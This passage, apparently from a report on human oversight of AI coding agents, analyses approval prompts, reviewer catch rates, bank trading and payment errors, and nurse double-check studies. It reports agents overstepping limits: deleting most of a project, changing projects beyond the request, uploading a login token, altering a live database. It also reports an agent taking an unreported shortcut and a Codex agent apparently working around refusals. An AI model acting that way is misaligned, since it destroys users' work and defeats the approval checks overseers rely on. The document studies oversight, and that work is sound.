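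These figures can't give an error rate, because that would require the total number of actions that agents took or users approved, and people don't post a report when an approved command works. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't been shown to cause harm. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Gemini for 32, but the difference could reflect how many people use each one or how readily they complain.

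The study also can't show whether slips are rarer than automatic approvals, because its categories for user review don't include slips. The Cursor user lost the files during the period it covers, but neither "auto-approved" nor "uninformative" describes how. People reporting a fault on GitHub also have more reason to describe what the software did than to admit they pressed Yes without reading.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, and the usage records described earlier show how many people turn prompts off. They also describe tools that offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and argue that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

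The reports don't show how many of the losses an approval prompt would have prevented. If the users in the 80 automatic-approval cases had reviewed the actions as well as Anthropic's testers did, they would have stopped only about 11. They would probably have done better than the testers, though, because their files were real.

Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of cases involved some permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to reverse. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of the cases where its reaction was known.

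### Whether the user ever saw a prompt

The Cursor user who lost work to a stray Enter got a prompt, but it appeared too late to read. Other people had turned off the protection themselves. Zhong and colleagues describe another Cursor user who disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Disabling it may have made sense for the duplicates, but it also removed the check on other deletions. If the user meant to turn the protection back on and forgot, that was a lapse.

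Users can also lose the chance to approve later actions by granting broad access at the start. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent went beyond the request and changed other projects too, though it may not have exceeded its permissions.

Sometimes the software shows no approval prompt. In *Codex Auto-Editing Files Without Permission in VS Code*, a user complains that Codex stopped requesting confirmation before changing project files. The user suspected a setting and didn't describe any damage. Zhong and colleagues list Codex among the tools whose policy allows changes inside the project, so it may have been working as designed.

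An approval prompt may also fail to pause the agent. A user in *Codex get stuck while executing command* reports that the prompt blocked the message box while the agent kept running commands in the background. Those commands may not have needed approval, but the user still couldn't type an instruction while they ran.

Anthropic lists two other incidents alongside the deleted branches: an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. The one-line public descriptions don't show whether an employee had approved either action.

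Refusals that prevent damage are much less likely to become public, because there is no lost project to write about. Collections of incidents will therefore make approval prompts look less useful than they are. Another programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* recalled an agent asking to delete the C drive, the main disk on most Windows computers. This programmer questions requests to delete things and prefers to carry out justified deletions personally.

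### What programmers say about reading prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. It recruited people through professional contacts, social media and online communities, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about agents.

Of the 107 respondents, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Yet 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. Some may have meant that they pay attention to which permissions an agent has, rather than to the text of each prompt.

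About three quarters of respondents also said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they do this in practice, people with a high approval rate could be approving many harmless requests with little checking and reading the few risky ones carefully. But they first have to recognise which requests are risky, and in scalex.dev's game, the threat players missed most often was one that looked routine.

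In the survey, 62 percent of respondents said they would never allow access to sensitive data, 56 percent ruled out administrator access and 23 percent ruled out deletion. People may act differently when a prompt appears, as some did in Yan's experiment.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely watched agents while the agents worked. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 69 percent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 40 percent said they let agents run with little active monitoring (respondents could choose several answers). The two studies' findings can both be true, since a person can step in without watching continuously.

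The samples also differ. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, about a year before the other study. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Participants mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to monitor. Agents that work for hours may need more monitoring.

Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe the shortcuts developers use when checking finished work. Developers treated an agent's plan as a record of what it had done, relied on passing tests, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer, who had released a feature in the programming language Go despite not knowing the language a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That developer may not have known enough to recognise an error.

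Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair when an agent writes more code than anyone has time to read, but Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed that passing tests are still an unreliable guide.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) put more of the responsibility on the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. They argue that an approval prompt is of little use unless the person knows how the agent can fail, can see what it has done and can change what it does next. Passi also worked on the interview study, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

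Passi and Singh's main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged those results across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The team found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached the answer.

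Someone asked to approve that result would have seen a believable number and had no obvious reason to object. But the researchers in the laboratory were examining finished work, not answering approval prompts, so the case is better evidence about judging results than about approving single actions. Showing people the full record might not help either. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question.

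Users who correctly reject an action can't always be sure they stopped it. The programmer whose agent had asked to delete the C drive also described refusing several requests from Codex during another job. After a while, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Its new approach may have been legitimate, but the programmer couldn't tell. A catch rate would count each refusal as a success even if the agent later did the same thing another way.

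## Trading and payment errors that passed their checks

When a bank sends the wrong order or payment, regulators and courts can demand its records and question its staff. The documents they publish sometimes cover every warning and every click, while people who describe their own errors on a forum usually leave out most of what was on the screen. The people in the bank cases weren't supervising AI agents, but they similarly had to decide whether to press a button that would release an action on hold.

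### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders worth $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the morning almost minute by minute.

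A client had asked to sell contracts tied to a world share index, and the trader wanted to offset part of the risk by selling a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool that could have built the basket wasn't working, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into the firm's order software.

The form had one field for the dollar value of the basket and another for the number of units of the index, and the trader had to fill in only one. The trader meant to enter a value of 58 million but typed it in the quantity field, a description-similarity slip (acting on the wrong one of two similar things). Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket worth more than $440 billion, with orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries.

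The trader did check the result. One field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, which the software calculated by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's closing price. That morning the price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was looking for 58 million, saw it and clicked Execute. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader looked only at this one. If the software had left the field blank when it had no price, the trader would have had to look elsewhere.

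At 08:56 a pop-up headed "Trade Limit Warning" appeared with 711 messages, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. The list mixed 65 hard blocks, which the trader could not override, with 646 soft blocks, which were warnings the trader could dismiss to proceed. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling through the list.

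Only one of those messages concerned the size of the whole basket, and the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom to find it. It gave no amount, only a statement that the total could not be found "due to lack of market data". Missing data had therefore impaired both the value field and the warning that should have backed it up.

The last screen, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", was much better. It showed 291 orders still in the basket, worth about $196 billion in total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, but the trader clicked OK.

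Neither regulator explains that last click. The FCA writes only that the trader did not appreciate the error. The trader may not have looked at the total, or may have misread it, which would be easy if the software displayed it as a string of twelve digits. The trader had also just confirmed the expected 58 million, so had little reason to look closely. Norman's argument about confirmations applies here, because the trader was sure about selling a basket and the error was in a detail of it.

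### What stopped most of the order

The table follows the order through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's figures.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trader sees the warnings and the confirmation, and cancels nothing | 0 | $0 |
| Trading system refuses orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
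| Trading system suspends orders after selling begins | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3 percent of the original basket, before the trader cancelled the rest. Automatic limits did much to keep the total down, and so did the trader's choice of a program designed to spread the sales over the day in small pieces. If the program had sent everything to the exchanges at once, the trader would have had almost no time to notice the error. When an agent runs a command to delete files, the user usually has no such time to notice and cancel it.

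Two groups of staff were supposed to monitor trading in real time, and neither warned the trader. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't pass them on. As European share prices fell, they called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause, without connecting the fall to their own firm's orders. The second group used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This group emailed the covering team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, received no answer, and followed up four hours later.

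The trader found the error by chance after opening a different system at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The system should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, which would gain value if share prices rose. Instead, it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order software, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then, an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4 percent. Citigroup lost $48 million.

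The trader finally noticed the error in a separate system that showed its effect on the desk's total position. The trader had a definite expectation of what that total should be, so an error this large was obvious. The earlier check had failed because the number on the screen came from the same wrong entry.

### Limits set too high, and a limit that London lacked

The hard blocks let $196 billion through because they applied a limit of $2 billion to each stock separately, and the average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion. The average order in the intended basket would have been worth about $166,000, so the limit was roughly 12,000 times that amount.

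Citigroup's New York desk introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket in May 2013, and the limit was $4 billion in 2022. London had only a soft block on the total, set at $100 million. The FCA concluded that a hard block like New York's would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the error and cut the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

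Even New York's limit would have missed many smaller slips. A trader who meant to enter $58 million and typed one extra zero would have created a $580 million basket, far below the $4 billion limit. London's soft block would have shown a pop-up warning for that order, but the trader would again have had to read it to catch the mistake. A lower hard limit would catch more slips, but it would also block more of the large orders that clients want.

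A hard block also depends on the procedure for changing its limit. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a given percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error more than two years later. At 15 percent, the control suspended only 8 orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority also reports that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders using a different Citigroup system made about 985 changes to a limit, 31 of them increases, without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed.

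### Warnings that appeared all the time

An earlier incident on the same desk makes the trader's decision to override 646 warnings less surprising. In November 2020, a trader there closed a pop-up warning that some orders would go out with price limits attached, and sent them anyway. The warning was accurate, because a software update had attached the limits by mistake. The trader noticed the error only because the orders were taking so long to complete, and Citigroup suffered a minor loss. The trader explained that colleagues "frequently received the pop-up due to market data and limit price issues".

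The notice doesn't give the frequency or the share of pop-ups that mattered, but it is direct evidence that people on the desk had learned to associate the box with technical nuisances. On a bank holiday, with one tool down and a price feed missing, another pop-up may have seemed like just another nuisance.

Citigroup's internal auditors had also warned in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders in the region had good reasons to override its soft blocks. The software showed the same pop-up for a harmless technical problem and for an order thousands of times too large. Regularly reviewing the overrides might have shown managers how many warnings were useless and given them a reason to remove those warnings.

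### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Nobody else approved the London trader's order before it went out. But in August 2020, three people reviewed a payment at Citibank, another part of the same group, and all three approved it with an error of nearly $900 million.

Citibank was handling a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It needed to send them $7.8 million in interest. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the payment was part of a restructuring that Citibank's software, Flexcube, couldn't handle directly. Staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest would leave the bank.

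Judge Jesse Furman tried the resulting lawsuit in New York. According to his 2021 opinion, the person entering the payment had to tick three boxes to divert money to the wash account, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", and enter the account's number beside each one, under the instructions in Citibank's manual. The employee ticked only "principal", so Flexcube prepared to send the whole amount to the lenders.

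Citibank required three people to handle each such payment, a procedure it called six-eye review. Their roles were as follows.

- **The maker**, a contractor, entered the payment and believed that ticking "principal" was enough to keep the principal inside the bank.
- **The checker**, another contractor, reviewed the maker's entry, found "principal" set to the wash account, and asked a manager for approval.
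- **The approver**, a senior manager at Citibank, reviewed the request and agreed, noting that the principal was going to the wash account.

All three held the same wrong belief about the software, so the entry looked correct to the checker and the approver. This was a mistake rather than a slip, although newspapers often called it a "fat finger" error. Reading the one ticked box more carefully could not have corrected it. Someone had to consult the manual or look at the total amount leaving the bank.

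Before the checker released the payment, Flexcube also displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and a prompt to continue, but it didn't show the amount. Because $7.8 million of interest was supposed to leave the bank, the same warning would have appeared for a correct payment. In signal detection terms, the warning gave the checker no sensitivity, since it didn't help distinguish a correct payment from one that also included the principal.

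Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money along with the interest, according to a case summary by Midpage (2022), a legal research service. Staff discovered the error the next day. The manager first reported that the wash account setting in Flexcube was faulty, which suggests the manager still believed that selecting the single box was enough.

When Citibank asked the lenders to return the money, some sent back about $385 million in total and others refused. Furman ruled that those who refused could keep roughly $500 million, but an appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022.

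### A reward in bitcoin and a share for one yen

Bithumb, one of South Korea's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, made a simpler error on 6 February 2026. It intended to pay 249 customers a total of 620,000 won, about $400, in promotional prizes. An employee selected bitcoin as the unit instead of won, and the software credited them with 620,000 bitcoin in total. One bitcoin cost about 98 million won on the exchange then, so the payout was about 98 million times too large.

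Bithumb credited roughly 15 times the bitcoin it held. The exchange's software recorded customers' balances in an internal ledger and didn't check a payout against actual holdings before crediting it. Bithumb's chief executive confirmed in parliament that an employee could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoin, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). The chief executive also said that Bithumb used to require more than one approval for such payments but had left that step out during a system upgrade.

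The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident* summarises an analysis by South Korea's central bank. Bithumb took 20 minutes to notice the error and another 20 to respond. Its fraud detection software didn't work properly, and staff learned of the error only because an employee looked at a test account included in the promotion. By then some customers had begun selling, and the price on the exchange had dropped to about 81 million won. The drop triggered automatic sales by other customers and the forced repayment of loans secured by bitcoin.

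Bithumb reversed 99.7 percent of the credits on the same day. Customers had already sold 1,788 bitcoin, and as of 9 February the exchange had yet to recover 125 of them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. Bithumb later paid customers about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, as Lee (2026) writes in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*.

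The same kind of slip had caused a scandal in South Korea in 2018, but Bithumb's software was evidently not built with that case in mind. An employee of Samsung Securities had entered a staff dividend as 1,000 shares per share instead of 1,000 won per share. The firm credited its staff with 2.8 billion shares that didn't exist, and some employees sold them.

Other exchanges had similar gaps. After the Bithumb error, regulators inspected the country's five largest exchanges. At four of them, a single employee or department head could approve a payout, and four did not automatically compare the planned payout with the one entered, according to a Korean news report, 채 (2026), *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*. The Financial Services Commission announced in *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) that exchanges would have to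 add a cross-check by another person, as well as software that blocks any payout whose unit or quantity differs from the plan.

At Bithumb, an automatic comparison of the payment with the plan would probably have been more reliable than a check by a person. The plan specified won, so software could have detected the difference every time. Someone checking a list of 249 small rewards might have concentrated on the names and amounts, which were correct, and overlooked the unit. But the comparison works only if someone has recorded the plan separately. If the employee had written "bitcoin" in the plan too, the software would have found no difference.

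In December 2005, a broker at Mizuho Securities in Japan swapped the price and the number of shares in a sell order. The client wanted to sell one share in J-Com, a newly listed recruitment company, for ¥610,000. The broker offered 610,000 shares for ¥1 each, although the company had issued only about 14,500. The software warned that the price was outside the permitted range, but the broker went ahead.

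Mizuho soon realised its mistake and tried repeatedly to cancel the order, but a fault in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's software prevented it. The firm had to buy back as many shares as it could and lost about ¥40 billion. A court later ordered the exchange to pay Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion of that because of the failed cancellations. Systems that rely on people noticing errors quickly also need a tested way to cancel.

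### Comparing the four errors

| Case | What went wrong | Warning | Second person | What stopped it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2022 | Value typed in the quantity field | 711 messages, then a total of about $196 billion | None before the order went out | Automatic limits stopped most of it, and the trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes | $48 million |
| Citibank, 2020 | One box ticked instead of three | Money will leave the bank, with no amount | Two more people approved it | Staff noticed the next day, after the money had gone | About $500 million at risk until the appeal |
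| Bithumb, 2026 | Bitcoin selected instead of won | None reported | Step left out in an upgrade | An employee checked a test account | 2.5 billion won in compensation, and some unrecovered bitcoin |
| Mizuho, 2005 | Price and quantity swapped | Price outside the permitted range | None reported | Mizuho bought shares back after it couldn't cancel | About ¥40 billion before damages |

Simple limits would have prevented at least two of these errors. Mizuho offered about 42 times as many shares as existed, and Bithumb credited far more bitcoin than it had. But Barchard and Pace's experiment suggests that checks for impossible values miss most slips, since hardly any of their students' typing errors were blank or out of range. Such checks would also miss a $540 payment sent to the wrong hotel. Errors make the news because they are enormous, which also makes them the easiest for a limit to catch.

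Like the user reports, these four cases can't show how often warnings and second checks succeed. Citigroup's traders may have cancelled hundreds of mistaken orders after reading the same confirmation screen, and no regulator would have written a notice about those orders. The cases prove that a gross error can get past each kind of check, but even a check that catches 99 errors in 100 will eventually miss one.

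The official accounts have their own slant. The British notices explain why the regulators fined Citigroup, so they describe its controls in detail but say very little about the trader's thinking. Because Citigroup settled in return for a 30 percent discount on the fines, no tribunal tested the findings. The Revlon opinion is more useful for learning what people believed because the employees involved gave evidence in court.

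The traders at Citigroup and Mizuho also differ from someone approving an agent's action, because they had entered the orders themselves. The London trader knew that the basket should be worth $58 million and could have checked the confirmation screen against that figure. An agent's approver often has no such figure in mind, which makes the task harder. The task may be easier in another way, because people checking their own entries may be more inclined to see what they meant to type. Citibank's checker and approver are a closer match. They reviewed an entry that someone else had prepared, along with an assurance that it was correct, much as a user reads an agent's command beneath the agent's description of it.

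### Does a second checker help?

After errors like these, organisations often require another approval. Bithumb promised to require at least two approvals for customer transfers and rewards. Hospitals have long used this remedy, and many require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient.

One of the few trials on real wards found that having two nurses give out drugs together modestly reduced errors. *Administering non-restricted medications in hospital* (Kruse, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) compared periods when nurses worked alone with periods when they worked in pairs, on Australian wards for older patients. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs alone and 2.12 in pairs, a reduction of 29 percent. If the second nurse had independently caught nine in ten errors, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3.

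A simulation gives some idea of which errors a second person catches. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check on the detection of medication errors* (2018), Douglass and colleagues had nurses prepare drugs for a simulated patient and planted two errors. Nurses detected a vial containing the wrong drug in 54 percent of the sessions with a single check and in all of those with a double check. Detection of a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight rose only from 9 to 33 percent. These figures are imprecise because the whole trial had only 43 pairs of nurses, but the difference makes sense, since anyone who reads the label can see that a vial is wrong, while a wrong dose looks fine until someone repeats the calculation. The error facing the three people at Citibank was more like the wrong dose.

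Double checks on real wards may also be less independent than the rules intend. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for most of those doses, and the nurses nearly always did one, but only about 1 percent of the required checks were independent. In the rest, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose they expected. The researchers found no significant link between these "primed" checks and fewer errors.

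Nurses did make fewer errors when they double-checked a drug voluntarily. They may have chosen to check when they felt unsure, and so paid more attention. More careful nurses may also do more voluntary checks. The study observed ordinary work and didn't assign nurses to a method, so it can't separate these explanations. The comparison for required checks is also weak, because very few of those doses went unchecked.

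People may also check less carefully because they know that someone else is checking. In *Automation bias and errors: Are crews better than individuals?*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two people monitoring a simulated flight missed about as many of the automation's errors as one person did. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) had 42 people inspect pictures of circuit boards. Half of them were told that a robot had already inspected the boards, and they could see its marks. Towards the end of the task, those people found an average of 3.3 of the remaining defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups had looked over nearly every board in full, so the researchers suspected that people following the robot were paying less attention as they looked.

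### Calculating the value of another check

THERP, the method for estimating operators' errors in nuclear plants, includes a formula for checks that depend on one another. Suppose a checker working independently would miss a fraction N of errors. If the previous person has already missed the error, the chance that this checker misses it too is

chance of a second miss = (1 + kN) / (k + 1)

where k is 19 for low dependence, 6 for moderate dependence and 1 for high dependence. With complete dependence, the second person always repeats the first one's miss. When N is close to zero, the formula gives the 5, 15 and 50 percent mentioned earlier.

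The table applies this to a three-person procedure like Citibank's. It assumes that the maker gets 1 payment in 100 wrong, and that each of the other two people would miss 1 error in 10 if they worked independently. These rates are invented.

| Dependence between people | Chance that each later person misses the error | Wrong payments sent, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 |
| Low | 14.5% | 2 |
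| Moderate | 23% | 5 |
| High | 55% | 30 |
| Complete | 100% | 100 |

The procedure stops 99 errors in 100 when the checkers are independent and 70 when their dependence is high, even though the people are just as capable. In the last row, the bank pays two extra salaries and sends as many wrong payments as it would without them. Citibank's procedure was in that row for errors caused by a shared false belief about the software. The same three people might have been close to the first row for a mistyped digit, because the checker and the approver could have noticed it without knowing anything about the boxes.

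Whether a second approver catches an error that the first missed depends on both the approvers and the error. Two programmers who both think that `origin` is a local folder will both approve the deletion of shared branches. A colleague who uses one of those branches would object, even with less technical skill. Choosing a second approver who knows something different may therefore help more than adding a third who has read the same description.

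Anthropic's experiment can be used to estimate the dependence between a person and an automated reviewer. Its testers missed 86.4 percent of all the planted dangerous commands and 94.8 percent of the 116 that the reviewer missed. With N = 0.864, THERP's formula gives 88.3 percent for moderate dependence and 93.2 percent for high dependence, so the measured 94.8 percent is slightly above "high". The estimate rests on only 6 catches among those 116 commands, and Swain and Guttmann devised the formula for trained operators who seldom err.

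## Calculating how many errors get through

A small model can combine the catch rates from the experiments with the slip rates from the laboratory. It shows roughly how many harmful actions would run, and how many of those would run because of slips. It has five quantities:

- n, the number of prompts
- b, the share of prompts that propose something harmful
- c, the chance that the person decides to reject a harmful action
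- s, the chance that someone who has decided to reject presses approve instead
- f, the share of harmless actions that the person rejects

To stop a harmful action, the person has to decide to reject it and then press the right key. The chance of both is c(1 − s), so

harmful approvals = n × b × [1 − c(1 − s)]

This example assumes 10,000 prompts, a harmful share (b) of 0.1 percent and a slip rate (s) of 0.5 percent. The slip rate is in the middle of the range suggested earlier for people choosing between two clearly labelled answers. The harmful share is closer to a guess. In the illustrative figures from Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewer denied about 1 percent of the actions it checked, ten times the share assumed here, but a denied action isn't necessarily harmful. Changing b would multiply harmful approvals from every cause by the same factor, so the proportion caused by slips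 would stay the same.

| Chance of deciding to reject a harmful action (c) | Harmful actions approved, out of 10 | Share of those caused by slips |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 8.65 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5.03 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.55 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.15 | 33% |
| 100% | 0.05 | 100% |

The first row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. Reviewers with that rate would approve about 8.6 of the 10 harmful actions, and eliminating slips would lower that number by less than 0.01. The 95 percent row describes a hypothetical careful reviewer who approves about one harmful action in 18. Slips cause roughly a tenth of those failures. They matter most when reviewers read carefully, because a slip, as counted here, can happen only after someone has decided to reject an action.

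A much higher slip rate wouldn't change this. According to *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices*, people miss about 3 percent of targets when pointing with a mouse. On the far too pessimistic assumption that every miss lands on the opposite answer, slips would cause 36 percent of the careful reviewer's failures but add only 0.04 to the testers' total of 8.6.

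The formula leaves out stray keypresses that approve a prompt before the person has read it. If such keypresses approved another 0.5 percent of prompts, the careful reviewer's total would rise from 0.55 to 0.59.

It also treats b and c as separate, although people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. At the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured in visual searches, making the tools people searched for ten times rarer would cut the misses in 10,000 pictures only from 160 to 30, or about fivefold. Likewise, if an agent made a tenth as many errors, the number that people missed would probably fall by less than a factor of ten. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) adds that this tendency is systematic, so pooling several people's answers may not average it out.

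### What a 97 percent approval rate can hide

The share of prompts that people reject is

rejection rate = b × c(1 − s) + (1 − b) × f

If b is 0.1 percent, 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. At the 97 percent approval rate of Claude Code's users, 300 of those 10,000 actions are rejected. That rate could come from a reviewer who rejects all 10 harmful actions and 290 harmless ones, or from one who rejects 300 harmless actions and misses every harmful one. Their values of f are nearly the same, at 2.9 and 3.0 percent respectively.

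Rejections fell from 7 to 3 percent between Anthropic's two reports. By the same arithmetic, if harmful actions were this rare throughout, nearly all of the fall must have come from people rejecting fewer harmless actions. The approval rate also doesn't put a useful limit on b. If people caught 13.6 percent of harmful actions and never rejected a harmless one, they would still approve 97 percent of prompts when 22 percent were harmful.

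A reviewer with a higher approval rate can also catch more harmful actions. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, the company's automated reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It also stopped 83 percent of the company's 52 recorded cases of overreach. At those rates, the reviewer would stop 8.3 of the 10 harmful actions and block 40 harmless ones, for an approval rate of 99.5 percent. This is only a rough comparison with people, because the two rates come from different samples and many of the harmless calls wouldn't have led to an approval prompt.

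Even this reviewer would block about five harmless actions for every harmful one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that when harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the false-alarm rate looks low. A person whose rejections nearly all turn out to be unnecessary may reasonably start rejecting fewer actions.

Review time would be more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer for complicated actions than for simple ones. Either could mean that attention is fading. But people also get faster as they learn, so review times would need to be checked against planted errors or approvals that people later regret.

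### What restoring alertness would gain

Anthropic's testers caught 17 percent of harmful actions early in their sessions and 5 percent late. Out of 10 harmful actions, people would approve 8.3 at the early rate and 9.5 at the late rate, so returning everyone from the late rate to the early one would stop 1.2 more. Most people aren't at the late rate, though. Raising the catch rate from the testers' average of 13.6 percent to the early rate would stop about a third of one more action in 10.

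Even those figures probably overestimate the effect of fewer prompts alone. The early and late groups were different people, and showing fewer prompts to people who click quickly wouldn't necessarily make them more careful.

Some of the removed prompts would also be for harmful actions. If a company removed half of the prompts at random, 5 of the 10 harmful actions would run without anyone seeing them. People at the early rate would approve about 4.2 of the other 5, so 9.2 would get through in total, compared with 8.6 before. Matching the testers' average would require at least 80 percent of the harmful actions (13.6 divided by 17) to still reach the person, unless a sandbox or a hard block made the rest harmless.

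In simulations that start with a better reviewer, reviewing fewer actions can stop more of the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled someone who judges perfectly for the first 25 prompts, then loses 2 percentage points of accuracy with each further prompt, down to a floor of 20 percent. Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The simulation used 125 actions, chosen to be difficult, and a language model scored their risk. When the simulated person reviewed every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when the person reviewed only the 64 percent of actions with the highest risk scores. A reviewer who starts at 100 percent can lose far more to fatigue than Anthropic's testers, who started at 17 percent.

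The estimate could be too low if the testers arrived already fatigued, because months with a tool that interrupts them less often might raise their early rate above 17 percent. No published experiment appears to have lasted long enough to test this.

### When to check a job with many steps

Removing prompts is easier to justify when someone can check several steps together and repair what went wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model of how often to do that. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something had gone wrong, they mostly followed the same cycle:

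1. **Confirm.** The person compares the result on the screen with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it looks wrong, they go back through the steps to find the first bad one. In one case the agent's log said it had clicked 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.
3. **Correct.** They tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** They wait while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

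Frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong. Rare checks leave more steps to search and repeat after an error. Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time until the job is finished for each possible position of the next check:

expected time = time to check + (chance that all steps so far are right × best time for the rest) + the sum, over each step that could be the first wrong one, of its probability × (time to diagnose, correct and redo + best time from there)

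The "best time for the rest" depends on where the later checks go, so the software starts at the last step and works backwards, keeping the fastest schedule for each remaining stretch. The best schedule spaces checks further apart when each check takes longer, and closer together when diagnosing or redoing work is slower. In one simulated 16-step job, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when each step was right 70 percent of the time or less, and a single check at the end when each was right 99 percent of the time.

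Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did each task once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. With the schedule, the average time fell from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks. The schedule reduced the time by about 29 percent when the agent's error came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late.

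The study probably overstates the benefit of intermediate checks. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, but at the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues gave the model, about a third of jobs should have had none. Extra checks on those jobs only add time. People also spent 78 percent of the total time waiting for the agent. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would save less from a shorter wait, and each extra check would interrupt them.

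The exact placement of the checks may matter less than their number. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules with randomly placed checks, and the best of these was only slightly slower than the model's schedule.

### A three-step example

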